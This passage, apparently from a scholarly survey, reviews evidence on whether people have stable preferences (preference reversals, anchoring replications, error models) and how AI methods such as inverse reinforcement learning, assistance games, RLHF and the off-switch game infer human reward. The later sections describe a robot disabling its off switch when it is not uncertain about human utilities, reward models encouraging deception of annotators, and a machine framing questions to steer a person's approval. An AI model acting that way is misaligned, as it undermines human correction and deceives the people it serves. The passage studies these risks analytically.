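The gap between buying and selling prices shrank a lot, and among the traders whose bids set the market price it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Preference reversals hardly changed. Loomes and colleagues suggest that the gap comes partly from bargaining habits that work badly in an auction. A seller who asks too much misses a good sale and can see that she did. But if she overvalues the $ bet because its prize catches her attention, she can't learn that from the auction.

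In *Market experience eliminates some anomalies*, Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found in two experiments that "just enough" exposure to a market removed the usual preference reversals, but more exposure produced reversals of the opposite kind. If people had been discovering a fixed preference, their bids should have stopped changing once they reached it. Braga and colleagues disagree with Loomes's group about the mechanism, because they found little sign of copying but strong evidence that people cut their bids after a bad result. On either account, bidders were responding to something other than their own tastes.

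Kim and Hoffman tried teaching people about the bets themselves. Before deciding anything, 42 of their 77 participants watched the experimenters play each bet ten times. Of those who then chose the P bet, 7 out of 26 priced the $ bet higher, compared with 9 out of 16 in the group that had not watched. This is the kind of learning Plott had in mind, although the numbers are small. The answers of those who watched were more consistent, but their prices were not sensible valuations. Those who chose the P bet asked an average of $5.16 for it, although it could never pay more than $4.

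### Familiar goods and real stakes

The best evidence for Plott outside the laboratory comes from people who trade for a living. In 2003 John List reported an experiment in which he gave visitors to a sports memorabilia show one of two items and offered to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have swapped. Less than a quarter of ordinary collectors did, compared with almost half of dealers.

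Perhaps people who don't get attached to their possessions become dealers. List addressed this possibility in a later field experiment, *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, by giving people market experience himself. He found that experience alone could eliminate the gap between buying and selling values. This is strong evidence about the endowment effect, but it doesn't extend to every anomaly. As Loomes and colleagues note, List also found that professional card dealers made a "more is less" error, valuing a larger set of cards below a smaller set that it contained.

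The Swedish economist Peter Bohm objected that nobody in ordinary life trades P bets. He offered two used cars to 26 students who wanted to buy one. The 1976 Volvo was dull and reliable, while the 1977 Opel had red plush upholstery and a good radio but was more likely to break down. Twenty-two students bid more for the car they had chosen, and the other four bid the same for both. Braga doubts that this tests the theory. The Opel's attractions were not sums of money, so scale compatibility gave no reason to expect people to overprice it. The students also had five days to think about just one pair of cars, long enough to notice that their bids ought to match their choice.

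Bohm's second study is harder to dismiss, because it used delayed payments, which had produced reversals before. People compared 1,000 kronor in three months with 1,200 kronor in fifteen months. When the payments were hypothetical, between 62% and 81% of those who chose the earlier payment priced the later one higher. Among 32 finance students bidding real money, only 15% of those who chose the earlier payment did so, and 18% of those who chose the later payment priced the earlier one higher. Real money and financial training together may have removed the effect, but the group was very small.

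The kind of experience also matters. When Hoeffler and Ariely gave students easy choices, with one plainly better option, the students became surer of their preferences but not as consistent as those who had faced real trade-offs. Confidence is therefore a poor sign of a settled preference. In another of their studies, 39 students repeatedly chose one of three microwave ovens and later rated all the ovens. They picked an oven they later rated below another on offer 60% of the time in the first half of the study and 49% of the time in the second. Practice helped, but picking at random would have produced a rate of only about two-thirds.

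Hoeffler and Ariely also distinguish stabilizing a taste from acquiring one. Most people dislike their first sip of beer, start with sweet, light beers and later prefer bitter ones. It is simpler to say that drinking beer changed what they liked than that it revealed a preference they had all along, which would mean that beginners who grimace at bitter beer already like it without knowing.

Itamar Simonson defended a middle position in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008). A shopper facing soft, medium and firm pillows may take the medium one as a compromise, and she might have chosen differently from another selection. But once she sleeps on it, she finds out whether it suits her, and that doesn't depend on the other pillows in the shop. Simonson called such lasting dispositions inherent preferences and thought researchers had neglected them by studying only the moment of choice. His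 argument works best for products that people try out. A council representative who decides how much habitat is worth in money never gets to test her answer this way.

### Replicating the arbitrary prices

The 2003 experiments on coherent arbitrariness had become some of the best-known evidence for constructed values, so economists repeated them. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found that arbitrary numbers had very weak effects on the prices people put on ordinary goods and no effect on the prices they put on gambles. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated an experiment with unpleasant noises and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

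The 2014 article also explains why one striking result should not convince anyone. Suppose a fraction π of the effects that researchers test for are real, a study detects a real effect with probability w, and it reports a false one with probability α. The chance that a reported effect is real is then

wπ / (wπ + α(1 − π)).

If one tested effect in ten is real, statistical power (w) is 0.8 and the significance threshold (α) is 0.05, the probability that a significant effect is real is 0.64. A successful independent replication raises it to about 0.97.

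Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson replied that the 2014 estimate was imprecise enough to be consistent with the original one, so it didn't show a failure to replicate. Later evidence is mixed. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) offered people an openly random price for a bottle of wine and found no effect in a large sample. But *Anchoring in Economics*, a meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021), found a moderate effect across published studies. An irrelevant number probably does affect prices in some settings, but an analyst shouldn't expect it to triple them, as it did for some products in 2003.

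Preference reversals have replicated more reliably. Kim and Hoffman's control group, tested in 2015, reversed 56% of the time after choosing the P bet, the same rate as in Grether and Plott's 1970s experiment.

### What random error can explain

A defender of fixed preferences can accept that reversals are real and attribute them to noise. Lichtenstein and Slovic's 1971 model of careless slips shows how far this can go. If p is again the share of people who truly prefer the P bet, and r and s are the chances of a slip in choosing and in pricing, the usual reversals outnumber the opposite ones by

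(2p − 1)(s − r),

as a share of all answers. The difference is zero if true preferences are evenly split or if people slip equally often in both tasks. Otherwise, slips that favour neither bet can still produce more reversals of one kind. An imbalance is therefore not enough to refute the model.

Solving for p, r and s in actual data shows what a defender of stable preferences has to believe. The calculation below uses the proportions Braga reports for Grether and Plott's experiment and leaves out ties.

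| Data | Truly prefer the P bet | Slip when choosing | Slip when pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grether and Plott, no incentives | no possible solution | | |
| Grether and Plott, with incentives | 12% | 32% | 8% |
| Loomes and colleagues, selling prices, round 1 | 13% | 37% | 3% |

Slips could have produced the answers people gave with incentives, but not the ones they gave without them. Even with incentives, this works only if nearly everyone prefers the $ bet, prices it correctly and then picks the wrong bet about a third of the time. Braga makes the related point that the effect of incentives depends on how researchers count reversals. Grether and Plott reported that incentives made reversals more common, and usual reversals did rise from 59% to 73% of P bet choices, but they fell slightly as a share of all answers, from 29% to 26%.

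Two other findings count against this reading of the data. In the 1990 study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, people who had reversed gave up the $ bet for less than their own price in 84% of cases. If their prices were right and only their choices were careless, they should have done so less than half the time. Cubitt, Munro and Starmer, whose experiment Braga describes, had people value bets by naming an equally good chance of winning £10 rather than a sum of money. The two kinds of reversal then became about equally common, although random slips should not depend on the unit of the answer.

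People may misjudge the value of each bet rather than slip when choosing between them, but their pricing errors would have to be lopsided to explain reversal rates as high as those observed, unless a great many of the choices were mistakes. If errors on both prices were as likely to be too high as too low, someone who valued the P bet more would price the $ bet higher less than half the time. In the first experiment of 1971, people priced the $ bet higher after 83% of their P bet choices.

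Butler and Loomes (2007) proposed that preference reversals could arise because people are unsure exactly how much a bet is worth to them. A person may be able to value a bet only within a range. For a 0.81 chance of £4 (the P bet), the range is narrow and can't extend above £4. For a 0.19 chance of £18 (the $ bet), it is wide and reaches much higher. If she names any figure within each range, she will often price the $ bet above the P bet, even though she would choose the P bet.

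Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, argued that noisy evaluation causes reversals and that overpricing of the $ bet makes one kind more common. They timed people's choices and found that those involved in reversals took significantly longer, as one would expect if people were unsure which bet was better.

The economist Glenn Harrison thought people make such errors because doing so costs them almost nothing. By his calculation, an inconsistent answer in these experiments lost a participant about 0.6 cents on average. Braga replies that this is a minimum, since no one can observe what a bet is worth to the participant, and that the true cost could easily be four times as high. When Harrison doubled the cost of any given error by narrowing the range of random offers, people reversed their preferences about as often as before.

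### Answers pulled towards the middle

More recent work gives the errors a definite form. In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked people to value gambles and then to say how sure they were that their answer was close to what the gamble was really worth to them. The less sure people were, the less their answers responded to the odds. Enke and Graeber explain this with a model in which a person's answer is a mixture,

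answer = λ × (her true value) + (1 − λ) × (a middling default),

and λ is smaller when she is less sure.

This could turn a stable preference into a reversal. Suppose a woman values the P bet at £3 and the $ bet at £2.50, and her default is £5. The P bet is easy to judge, so λ is 0.9 and she names £3.20. The $ bet is harder, so λ is 0.6 and she names £3.50. An observer who knew λ and the default could recover £3 and £2.50. If he mistakenly thought the default was £3, he would put the $ bet at about £3.83 and wrongly conclude that she preferred it. The model supports the claim that stable preferences exist, but recovering them depends on the default, which nobody observes directly.

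Ryan Oprea tested how much of people's apparent taste for risk comes from the difficulty of the task. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), he described a gamble as a hundred boxes, some containing money, from which one would be opened at random. He also offered a riskless version that paid the average of all the boxes. If ten boxes held $25 and the rest were empty, the riskless version was worth exactly $2.50. People overvalued and undervalued the riskless versions in much the same pattern as the gambles, although attitudes to risk could not have been the reason.

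Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) objected in a comment that many of Oprea's participants had misunderstood the riskless versions of the gambles, and that the pattern did not hold among those who had answered the comprehension questions correctly. If Oprea is right, some supposed preferences about risk are mistakes in arithmetic. That would support the idea of a simpler underlying preference, but it would also mean that utility functions fitted to people's choices between gambles partly measure how well they calculate.

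### The rational agent inside

To judge whether a policy makes people better off, welfare economists need to know what those people want. Once they accepted that choices contain errors, many turned to latent preferences, the consistent preferences a person is supposed to have once errors and biases are removed. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) showed how to calculate them. The woman who found $40 exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of $100 was assigned a utility of 0.6 for $40. But experiments suggest that people treat a 0.6 chance as if it were about 0.47. If she did so too, her utility for $40 is really 0.47, and an analyst who uses the true odds should tell her to take the gamble, even though she said she was indifferent.

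This helps her if she underweighted the 0.6 because she misjudged the odds, but not if she simply cares about certainty.

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, tried to avoid guessing at what a person is thinking. They count one option as better for her than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is presented. Suppose she would sell a bet for £4 when asked one way but insist on £6 when asked another. An offer of £7 is then better for her than the bet and an offer of £3 is worse, but their rule does not rank an offer of £5 against the bet. Economists can rank more options by discarding choices in which she misunderstood what was on offer, for example because she misread the prize. This does little for preference reversals, where people can understand both bets perfectly and still give conflicting answers.

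Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, argue that the whole approach treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its wishes, and that nothing in psychology supports this picture. They imagine a cafeteria customer with unlimited powers of reasoning who feels more like eating cake when it is at the front of the counter. He knows all the facts and makes no logical error, yet his choice depends on the display, and better reasoning would not tell him whether he "really" prefers the cake or the fruit.

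The philosopher Daniel Hausman answered that economists can correct people's mistakes without believing in an inner agent. Someone who orders a dish without knowing that it contains nuts has made a mistake by her own standards, and we can say so without a theory of the mind. But this defence only covers errors that people would recognise. Infante and colleagues' customer has no such error to recognise, and neither does the student from 1971 who called both of his methods sound and kept his answers.

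### Where stable preferences are most plausible

The evidence for a stable ranking is strongest where people repeatedly live with the results of their choices, or where the options differ on only one scale.

| Domain | Support for a stable ranking | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| More or less of the same thing | Strong | Arbitrary numbers changed people's prices for a noise, but they still asked more for longer noises. |
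| Goods people use or trade often | Fairly strong | Experience removes the endowment effect, though it can also change tastes. |
| Delayed payments, for people trained in finance | Moderate | Reversals became few and balanced with real money, but in one small group. |
| Simple gambles | Mixed | Choices are mostly transitive, but prices conflict with them even after practice. |
| Money values for unfamiliar goods | Weak | The method and the starting figure can both affect the answer. |
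| Trade-offs between unlike public goods | Weakest | People rarely make them and get little feedback on whether they were right. |

It is hard to tell whether people have stable preferences about decisions such as major surgery. A patient may care deeply about pain, mobility and length of life, and may rank outcomes on each as firmly as she ranks everyday goods. But she may have to trade them off only once. She can learn afterwards how the operation turned out, but not how she would have felt after the treatment she refused.

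## AI systems that infer an unknown human reward, 2000 to today

Engineers who want a machine to act for someone have to give it a way to work out what that person wants. Since the late 1990s, many of them have assumed that the person has a reward function, which the machine can estimate from what the person does or says.

### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. Normally a programmer supplies the reward function. Early in 1997 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted to apply the method to the movements of flies and cockroaches, but he and his colleagues didn't know what reward the insects were maximising. Russell (2019) recalls in *Human Compatible* that he was walking to the supermarket when he noticed how the slope and the uneven paving changed his gait. He realised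 that he had the problem backwards, because he already had the insects' behaviour and needed to work out the reward.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Behaviour is optimal if it maximises the expected value of

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …,

where s₀, s₁ and s₂ are the successive states of the world, R gives the reward for each, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with R and looks for the behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for R.

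Usually many reward functions fit the same behavior. Suppose a woman walks past the tea room every morning to reach a coffee machine one step further on, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If coffee is worth 10 to her and tea 8, her walk is optimal, since 0.9 × 10 is more than 8. It is also optimal if tea is worth −5, or if everything is worth zero, since every route is then equally good. If the coffee ran out, a machine that had inferred 8 for tea would bring her tea, while one that had inferred −5 would bring her nothing.

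Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour. Early algorithms chose among them by favouring those that made this behaviour score much higher than the alternatives. In this example that rule favours −5, although nothing the woman did shows that she dislikes tea. Because a reward of zero fits any behaviour, finding a reward function that fits is not evidence that she had one.

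*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts an "inference culture" in economics, which is concerned with recovering people's preferences from data, with a "control culture" in reinforcement learning, which is mainly concerned with building a machine that acts well. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that its algorithm could perform nearly as well as an expert even if it never recovered the expert's reward function. For example, if a driver cares about speed and smoothness in unknown proportions, a machine that matches her average speed and smoothness gets the same total reward as she does, whatever the proportions are.

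That guarantee would hold even if her weights changed with how someone asked about them, because the two totals are equal under any weights. But it only makes the machine about as good as the driver at the kind of driving she has demonstrated. The machine needs the weights to improve on her or to handle a trade-off she never faced.

Pieter Abbeel's later work on model helicopters is an example of successfully inferring a goal. Russell explains that copying a pilot's control movements fails because the conditions are never quite the same twice. The algorithm instead inferred the path the pilot was trying to fly, then flew it better than he did, since human pilots react slowly and keep correcting small mistakes. A pilot attempting a loop surely has a loop in mind beforehand, so it makes sense to say that the algorithm found his goal and removed his errors.

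### Choices that are only probably the best

Real people don't act optimally, so researchers needed a rule for their errors. The common one, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace through earlier work, describes a "noisily expert" person. Her chance of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward:

P(a) = exp(βr(a)) / [exp(βr(a)) + exp(βr(b)) + …],

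with one term in the denominator for each option. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best.

Suppose β is 1 and a machine assigns equal probability to a traveller valuing an aisle seat 1 point more than a window seat and to her valuing it 1 point less. In the first case she takes the aisle 73% of the time, and in the second 27%. After seeing her take the aisle once, the machine should give the first case a probability of 0.73, and after seeing her take it twice, 0.88.

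The noise also helps with the problem of the tea room. If the traveller always took the better seat, her choices would show only which seat was better. But she errs more often when the seats are close in value, so the frequency of her errors shows how close they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly found, when they simulated people teaching a robot, that the robot did best when it expected an intermediate amount of noise. It learned nothing from what it saw if it expected too much noise. If it expected too little, many reward functions predicted the same path.

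However, choices can't separate β from the size of the rewards. Someone who cares twice as much about her seat but chooses half as carefully makes the same choices. The rule is also a strong version of the access claim, since it specifies exactly what form the errors take. Under the rule, errors depend only on the rewards of the options, so it can't describe someone who overvalues a bet with a large prize whenever she answers in dollars.

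### A game in which one player knows the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person acts as though nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this was a mistake, because a person who wants a robot to learn will behave differently. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee might explain the steps and show it where she keeps the spare beans, which would be inefficient if she were making coffee alone. They also pointed out that a robot that learns she wants coffee should not start wanting coffee for itself.

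They therefore proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now usually called an assistance game. It has these parts:

- a set of world states, and a set of actions for the human and for the robot;
- a rule giving the probability of each next state, depending on the current state and both players' actions;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H and a_R are the two actions and θ stands for what the human wants;
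- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor.

Before the first move, nature draws the reward parameter θ, which only the human observes. The human and the robot then act and receive the same reward, so the robot does well only by giving the human what she wants.

In their example, θ is the value in dollars of a paperclip, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ is 0.45 and the human is working alone, she should make two staples, worth $1.10, because one of each is worth $1.00. But if the robot responds to two staples with 90 more, it adds $49.50, and if it responds to one of each with 50 of each, it adds $50. Making one of each then loses her 10 cents on her own items but gains 50 cents on the robot's. In the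 best solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554.

The same action therefore indicates different things about θ in different settings. If she is alone, making one of each is best only when θ is exactly 0.5, but if she is teaching, it means that θ lies somewhere in that range. An assistance game can accommodate people who answer differently when the question changes. It requires that θ be invariant and that the robot correctly model how θ produces each answer.

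Recent work mostly keeps this structure. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human knows the objective, the robot initially doesn't, and the human's strategy can depend on the robot's current beliefs. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes assistance as a signalling game. The human's private information is a utility function plus random noise, and she sends a set of preferences that the robot uses to estimate the function.

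*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the human's preferences to change from round to round, but assumes the entire sequence is fixed before play begins. The model can therefore include a person who tires of coffee in the spring, but not one who stops liking coffee because of something the assistant did, which is the kind of change the stability claim rules out.

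### Building houses from a hidden blueprint

For years researchers tried assistance games only on tiny problems, with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, scaled them up to more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Their assistant helps a player build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. The player can see a transparent blueprint of the finished house, but the assistant can't. Both earn a point each time either one correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point for each incorrect placement or removal.

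Most of a standard learning algorithm's early guesses about blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The new algorithm separates prediction from action. A neural network estimates which block belongs at each location and what the player will do next, and the assistant uses those estimates to plan ahead.

Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated player to train their assistant, and the noisy-choice rule did badly in this role. They compared eight models with recordings of five people building houses. Two of the models assumed that players choose roughly optimally for their reward, and one of these used an approximation to the noisy-choice rule. After three minutes, these two models had completed about 80% of the house, while real players had completed 25%. The two models also predicted individual actions far worse than models that imitated the recordings. The best assistants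 were trained with a simulated player that combined imitation and planning.

Five people is a small sample, but the failure is informative because their goal was known from the blueprint in front of them. Even when the design ensures that a goal exists and is stable, a machine can infer the wrong goal if it has the wrong account of how people's goals lead to actions.

With the final assistant's help, simulated players needed about 179 building actions instead of 245, and the assistant built about a quarter of the house. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others. This is good evidence that a machine can work out a complicated goal from someone's behaviour, but it doesn't show that people have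 such goals when they haven't been given a blueprint.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to language models. One model would play the user, who would again start with a definite goal, taken from a dataset of written task descriptions. Another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, they suggest that the goal could include tests the user never sees, so that the assistant has a reason to find bugs the user would miss. The goal would then contain more than the user knows, and the designers would have decided what counts as success.

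### Learning a reward from comparisons

Most companies train their assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or a variant of it. They start with a language model trained on a large body of text and then on examples of good responses. Annotators choose the better of two responses to the same request. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the company then trains the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

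The usual formula for the reward model comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))].

This is the noisy-choice rule with two options and β set to 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' judgements as probable as possible. If annotators prefer A to B in a share p of comparisons, the best-fitting difference between A's score and B's is ln(p/(1 − p)).

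The formula restricts which judgements the model can represent. If people prefer A to B by odds of two to one and B to C by three to one, the formula implies that they prefer A to C by six to one. If they instead prefer C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three results, just as no utility function can represent cyclic preferences.

Each model relies on the hidden-utility premise in its own way.

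| Model | Existence | Stability | Invariance | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | One reward function lies behind the behaviour. | It stays the same while the machine watches. | It carries over to new situations. | People act optimally, or err by the noisy-choice rule. |
| Assistance game (2016) | Nature draws θ before the first move. | Neither player can change θ. | The same θ lies behind all her actions, which may vary with the setting. | The machine has a correct model of how θ leads to actions. |
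| RLHF with Bradley–Terry | Each response has one score. | Earlier comparisons don't change the score. | The score is the same whatever the response is up against. | Annotators err as the formula says. |

These entries describe what must be true for the learned reward to represent what people want. A company could claim only that its reward model predicts which response annotators will pick. That claim requires only that the annotators' judgements fit a single scale, whether they had held those views for years or formed them on the spot. But a company that trains an assistant to maximise the model's scores is treating them as a measure of what is good, and predicting annotators' choices isn't enough to justify that.

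Laidlaw and colleagues raise two further problems with RLHF. Annotators can be fooled into approving unhelpful responses, which rewards deception. Because annotators usually judge single responses, training also discourages the assistant from asking what the user meant. In an assistance game, reward depends on θ rather than approval, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling the user. This advantage exists only if the user has a θ that her approval can misrepresent.

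### Feeding the casino bets to a reward model

Lichtenstein and Slovic's Las Vegas players chose the two bets about equally often but priced the $ bet higher about 88% of the time. Suppose an engineer fits a Bradley–Terry model to these conflicting answers, counting each choice and each pair of prices as one comparison. The gap in reward she infers between the bets depends on how many choices and how many pairs of prices she collects.

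| Share of comparisons from choices | Wins for the $ bet | Learned gap in favour of the $ bet |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 0 |
| Three-quarters | 59.5% | 0.4 |
| Half | 69% | 0.8 |
| One-quarter | 78.5% | 1.3 |
| None | 88% | ln(0.88/0.12), or 2.0 |

With an equal mixture, the learner estimates that the $ bet is 0.8 points better and predicts that people will favour it 69% of the time, which matches neither their choices nor their prices. More data of the same kind would only narrow the estimate around 0.8.

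This calculation pools people, so a gap of 0 could mean that every player was indifferent, or that half strongly preferred one bet and half strongly preferred the other. Estimating a separate reward for each player would fix that, but it would not remove the conflict. Players who had chosen the P bet still priced the $ bet higher 87% of the time, so most of them would have contradictory data of their own.

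The engineer could also tell the learner which answers were choices and which were prices, and let it estimate a bias for one of the methods. The learner could then fit the data perfectly in two ways. It could give the bets equal rewards and assume that pricing adds 2.0 to the $ bet, or it could give the $ bet an advantage of 2.0 and assume that choosing subtracts 2.0 from it. These lead to different recommendations for someone who can have only one bet, and the answers can't show which is right.

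### What Russell says about preferences

Russell, one of the inventors of the formal models, doubts their premise that people have a hidden true utility function. His *Human Compatible* sets out three principles for AI: a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he adds that people can't necessarily articulate their values, so machines must respond to those values "whatever they are".

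When he introduces the principles, he asks whether people have preferences in any meaningful or stable sense. He answers that a preference is "an idealization that fails to match reality in several ways". For example, adults don't have the preferences they were born with. He adopts the idealization "for now" and postpones discussing how it fails until a later chapter.

He compares the perfectly rational human in his theorems to the perfectly rigid beam in an engineer's calculation, which doesn't exist but can give useful results, and adds that the idealization is probably much worse for humans. He also lists "roughly coherent and more-or-less stable preferences about the future" among the assumptions without which the project would be hopeless. He says the plasticity of preferences presents "a serious philosophical challenge" to the idea of provably beneficial AI.

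Russell also gives an example of machines changing what people want. Social media companies design algorithms to maximise clicks. He argues that such an algorithm gets more clicks by changing people's preferences so that their clicks are easier to predict than by showing them what they already like. This may mean making their politics more extreme. The 2016 assistance game can't represent this, because no action in it alters θ.

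His account of how choices relate to preferences is closer to the older economics. He treats choices as imperfect evidence of underlying preferences, because humans are imperfect, and thinks a preference that affected no actual or hypothetical choice would probably be meaningless. This account leaves open what a machine should conclude when two equivalent questions produce opposite choices.

One of his warnings does apply to that case. A robot that rules out a person's true preferences from the start can become certain of something false. If it is sure that she values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, but she values it at 12, it will settle on 25 and stop asking. If she values paperclips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 cents at weekends, a robot looking for a single number has also ruled out her true preferences.

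His solution is never to rule out a logically possible preference, though he admits that this is hard in practice and that he knows of no working robot that does it. The learner in the casino makes the same kind of error, because it looks for one gap where the players show two. A broader set of hypotheses would let it represent both, but it would still have to decide which one to act on.

### Letting someone reach the off switch

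Russell wants machines to be uncertain about human preferences mainly because the uncertainty gives them an incentive to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modeled this incentive for a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a human decide. They assume that the human can be described as acting, at least probabilistically, in accordance with a utility function, although she can't write it down. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this assumption explicit by having nature pick the action's utility, which the human knows and the robot does not.

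Russell's example is a robot deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. With simpler numbers than his, suppose the booking is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot books at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. Asking her is better than either if she always decides correctly, because she would allow a good booking and stop a bad one, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

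Now suppose she decides correctly with probability r, whether the hotel is good or bad. Asking is then worth

0.6 × r × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − r) × 10 = 10r − 4.

Booking without asking is worth 2, so the robot should ask only when r, her chance of being right, is greater than 0.6. If she is right 90% of the time, asking is worth 5. If she chooses at random, it is worth only 1. The threshold equals the robot's own chance of being right if it books, because when the stakes are equal on both sides, whoever is more likely to be right should decide.

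Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. If the human is rational, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If she makes noisy choices and the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of asking is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction).

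Here π′ is the rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises with its value to her, E[π′] is the average of π′ over the robot's belief, and P(correction) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Asking helps when the robot is very unsure of the value and her answer is sensitive to it. If her answer does not depend on the value, asking never does better than acting on the robot's best guess. *Human Compatible* gives the example of a two-year-old passenger, who should not be able to switch off a self-driving car on the freeway.

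*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result for a robot that learns a human's utilities from the preferences she communicates. If the human is only boundedly rational, the robot will disable its off switch unless it is uncertain about her utilities.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot that overstated its uncertainty had a stronger incentive to ask but produced less value for its owner, and that the loss grew when the robot had more actions to choose from. They also note that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in the model. If the robot could learn an action's value in another way, it might disable its off switch, learn the value that way, and decide for itself.

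### What being right requires

To calculate r, someone has to compare the human's answer with the action's true value to her. They can't make that comparison if she had no such value before the robot asked.

The council representative's choices implied a weight of 0.7 for habitat, but her matching answers implied 0.4. A machine proposes riverbank plan A, and the council will adopt plan B if she stops it. Plan A is better by 14 points at a weight of 0.7 and worse by 22 at 0.4. If the machine asks her to choose between the plans, she lets it go ahead. If it asks her to fill in a matching cost, her answer implies that it should stop. Each answer is correct by the weight it implies and mistaken by the other, so she has no probability of being right until someone decides which weight to judge her by.

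If whatever she answers counts as right, then r is 1 by definition and asking always looks best. But a machine that can choose the question can use it to determine her answer. It could get plan A approved by asking her to choose, without ever touching the off switch. The off-switch game excludes this by fixing the action's value before the robot moves.

Still, the argument for deference needs much less than a complete hidden utility function. The game compares one action with switching the machine off, so the human doesn't have to rank anything else. To be right, she only has to judge correctly whether the action is better or worse for her than stopping it. Her view has to stay the same only long enough for the decision to serve her, and only across the different ways this machine might phrase the question. The bell curve, the exponential rule for errors and the exact numerical values make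 the calculations easier, but the basic argument doesn't depend on them.

It does need three things. The machine must be unsure whether the action is good for her. There must be a standard of what is good for her that doesn't depend on how the machine asks. And her answer must reflect that standard accurately enough to improve on the machine's own guess.

People can meet these conditions without having settled trade-offs. If the machine is about to book a hotel in the wrong city, its owner will stop it, and she will be right to do so however she weighs comfort against price. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe in a footnote that even a robot that knew her utility function exactly might lack some crucial fact that she has. She would then have good reason to stop the robot, and it would have good reason to let her, even though it had nothing to learn about her preferences.

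The riverbank case is harder, because the representative may know every fact and still have no fixed rate for trading habitat against money. The council gave her the decision, which may be a good reason to ask her anyway. But that reason rests on her authority, and the off-switch game treats her answer only as evidence. A machine that could predict her answer perfectly would gain nothing in the game by asking her, even though it would still have to ask if the decision is hers.

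## Objections to the fixed reward within AI research, 2017–2026

The off-switch game treats a person's answer as evidence about her reward, so the machine needs a correct account of how her answers depend on what she wants. By 2017 AI researchers were finding serious faults in their accounts of this. They first questioned whether the reward could be learned, and later whether it existed or stayed the same. They reached most of these doubts through their own models and borrowed unevenly from the psychologists who had studied constructed preferences.

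### How a wrong model of the person misleads

Steinhardt and Evans, machine-learning researchers who thought inverse reinforcement learning promising, described in 2017 how it fails when its model of the person is wrong. If a man walks to a café and finds it closed, a machine that assumes he knew the opening hours will infer that he wanted a walk. If a woman keeps forgetting her password, a machine that doesn't allow for forgetting may infer that she intends to keep resetting it. If someone attacks a pilot and he hits back by reflex, the machine needs an assumption about whether reflexes are evidence of values. It can't learn this from recordings of behaviour, which don't show the mental process behind the action.

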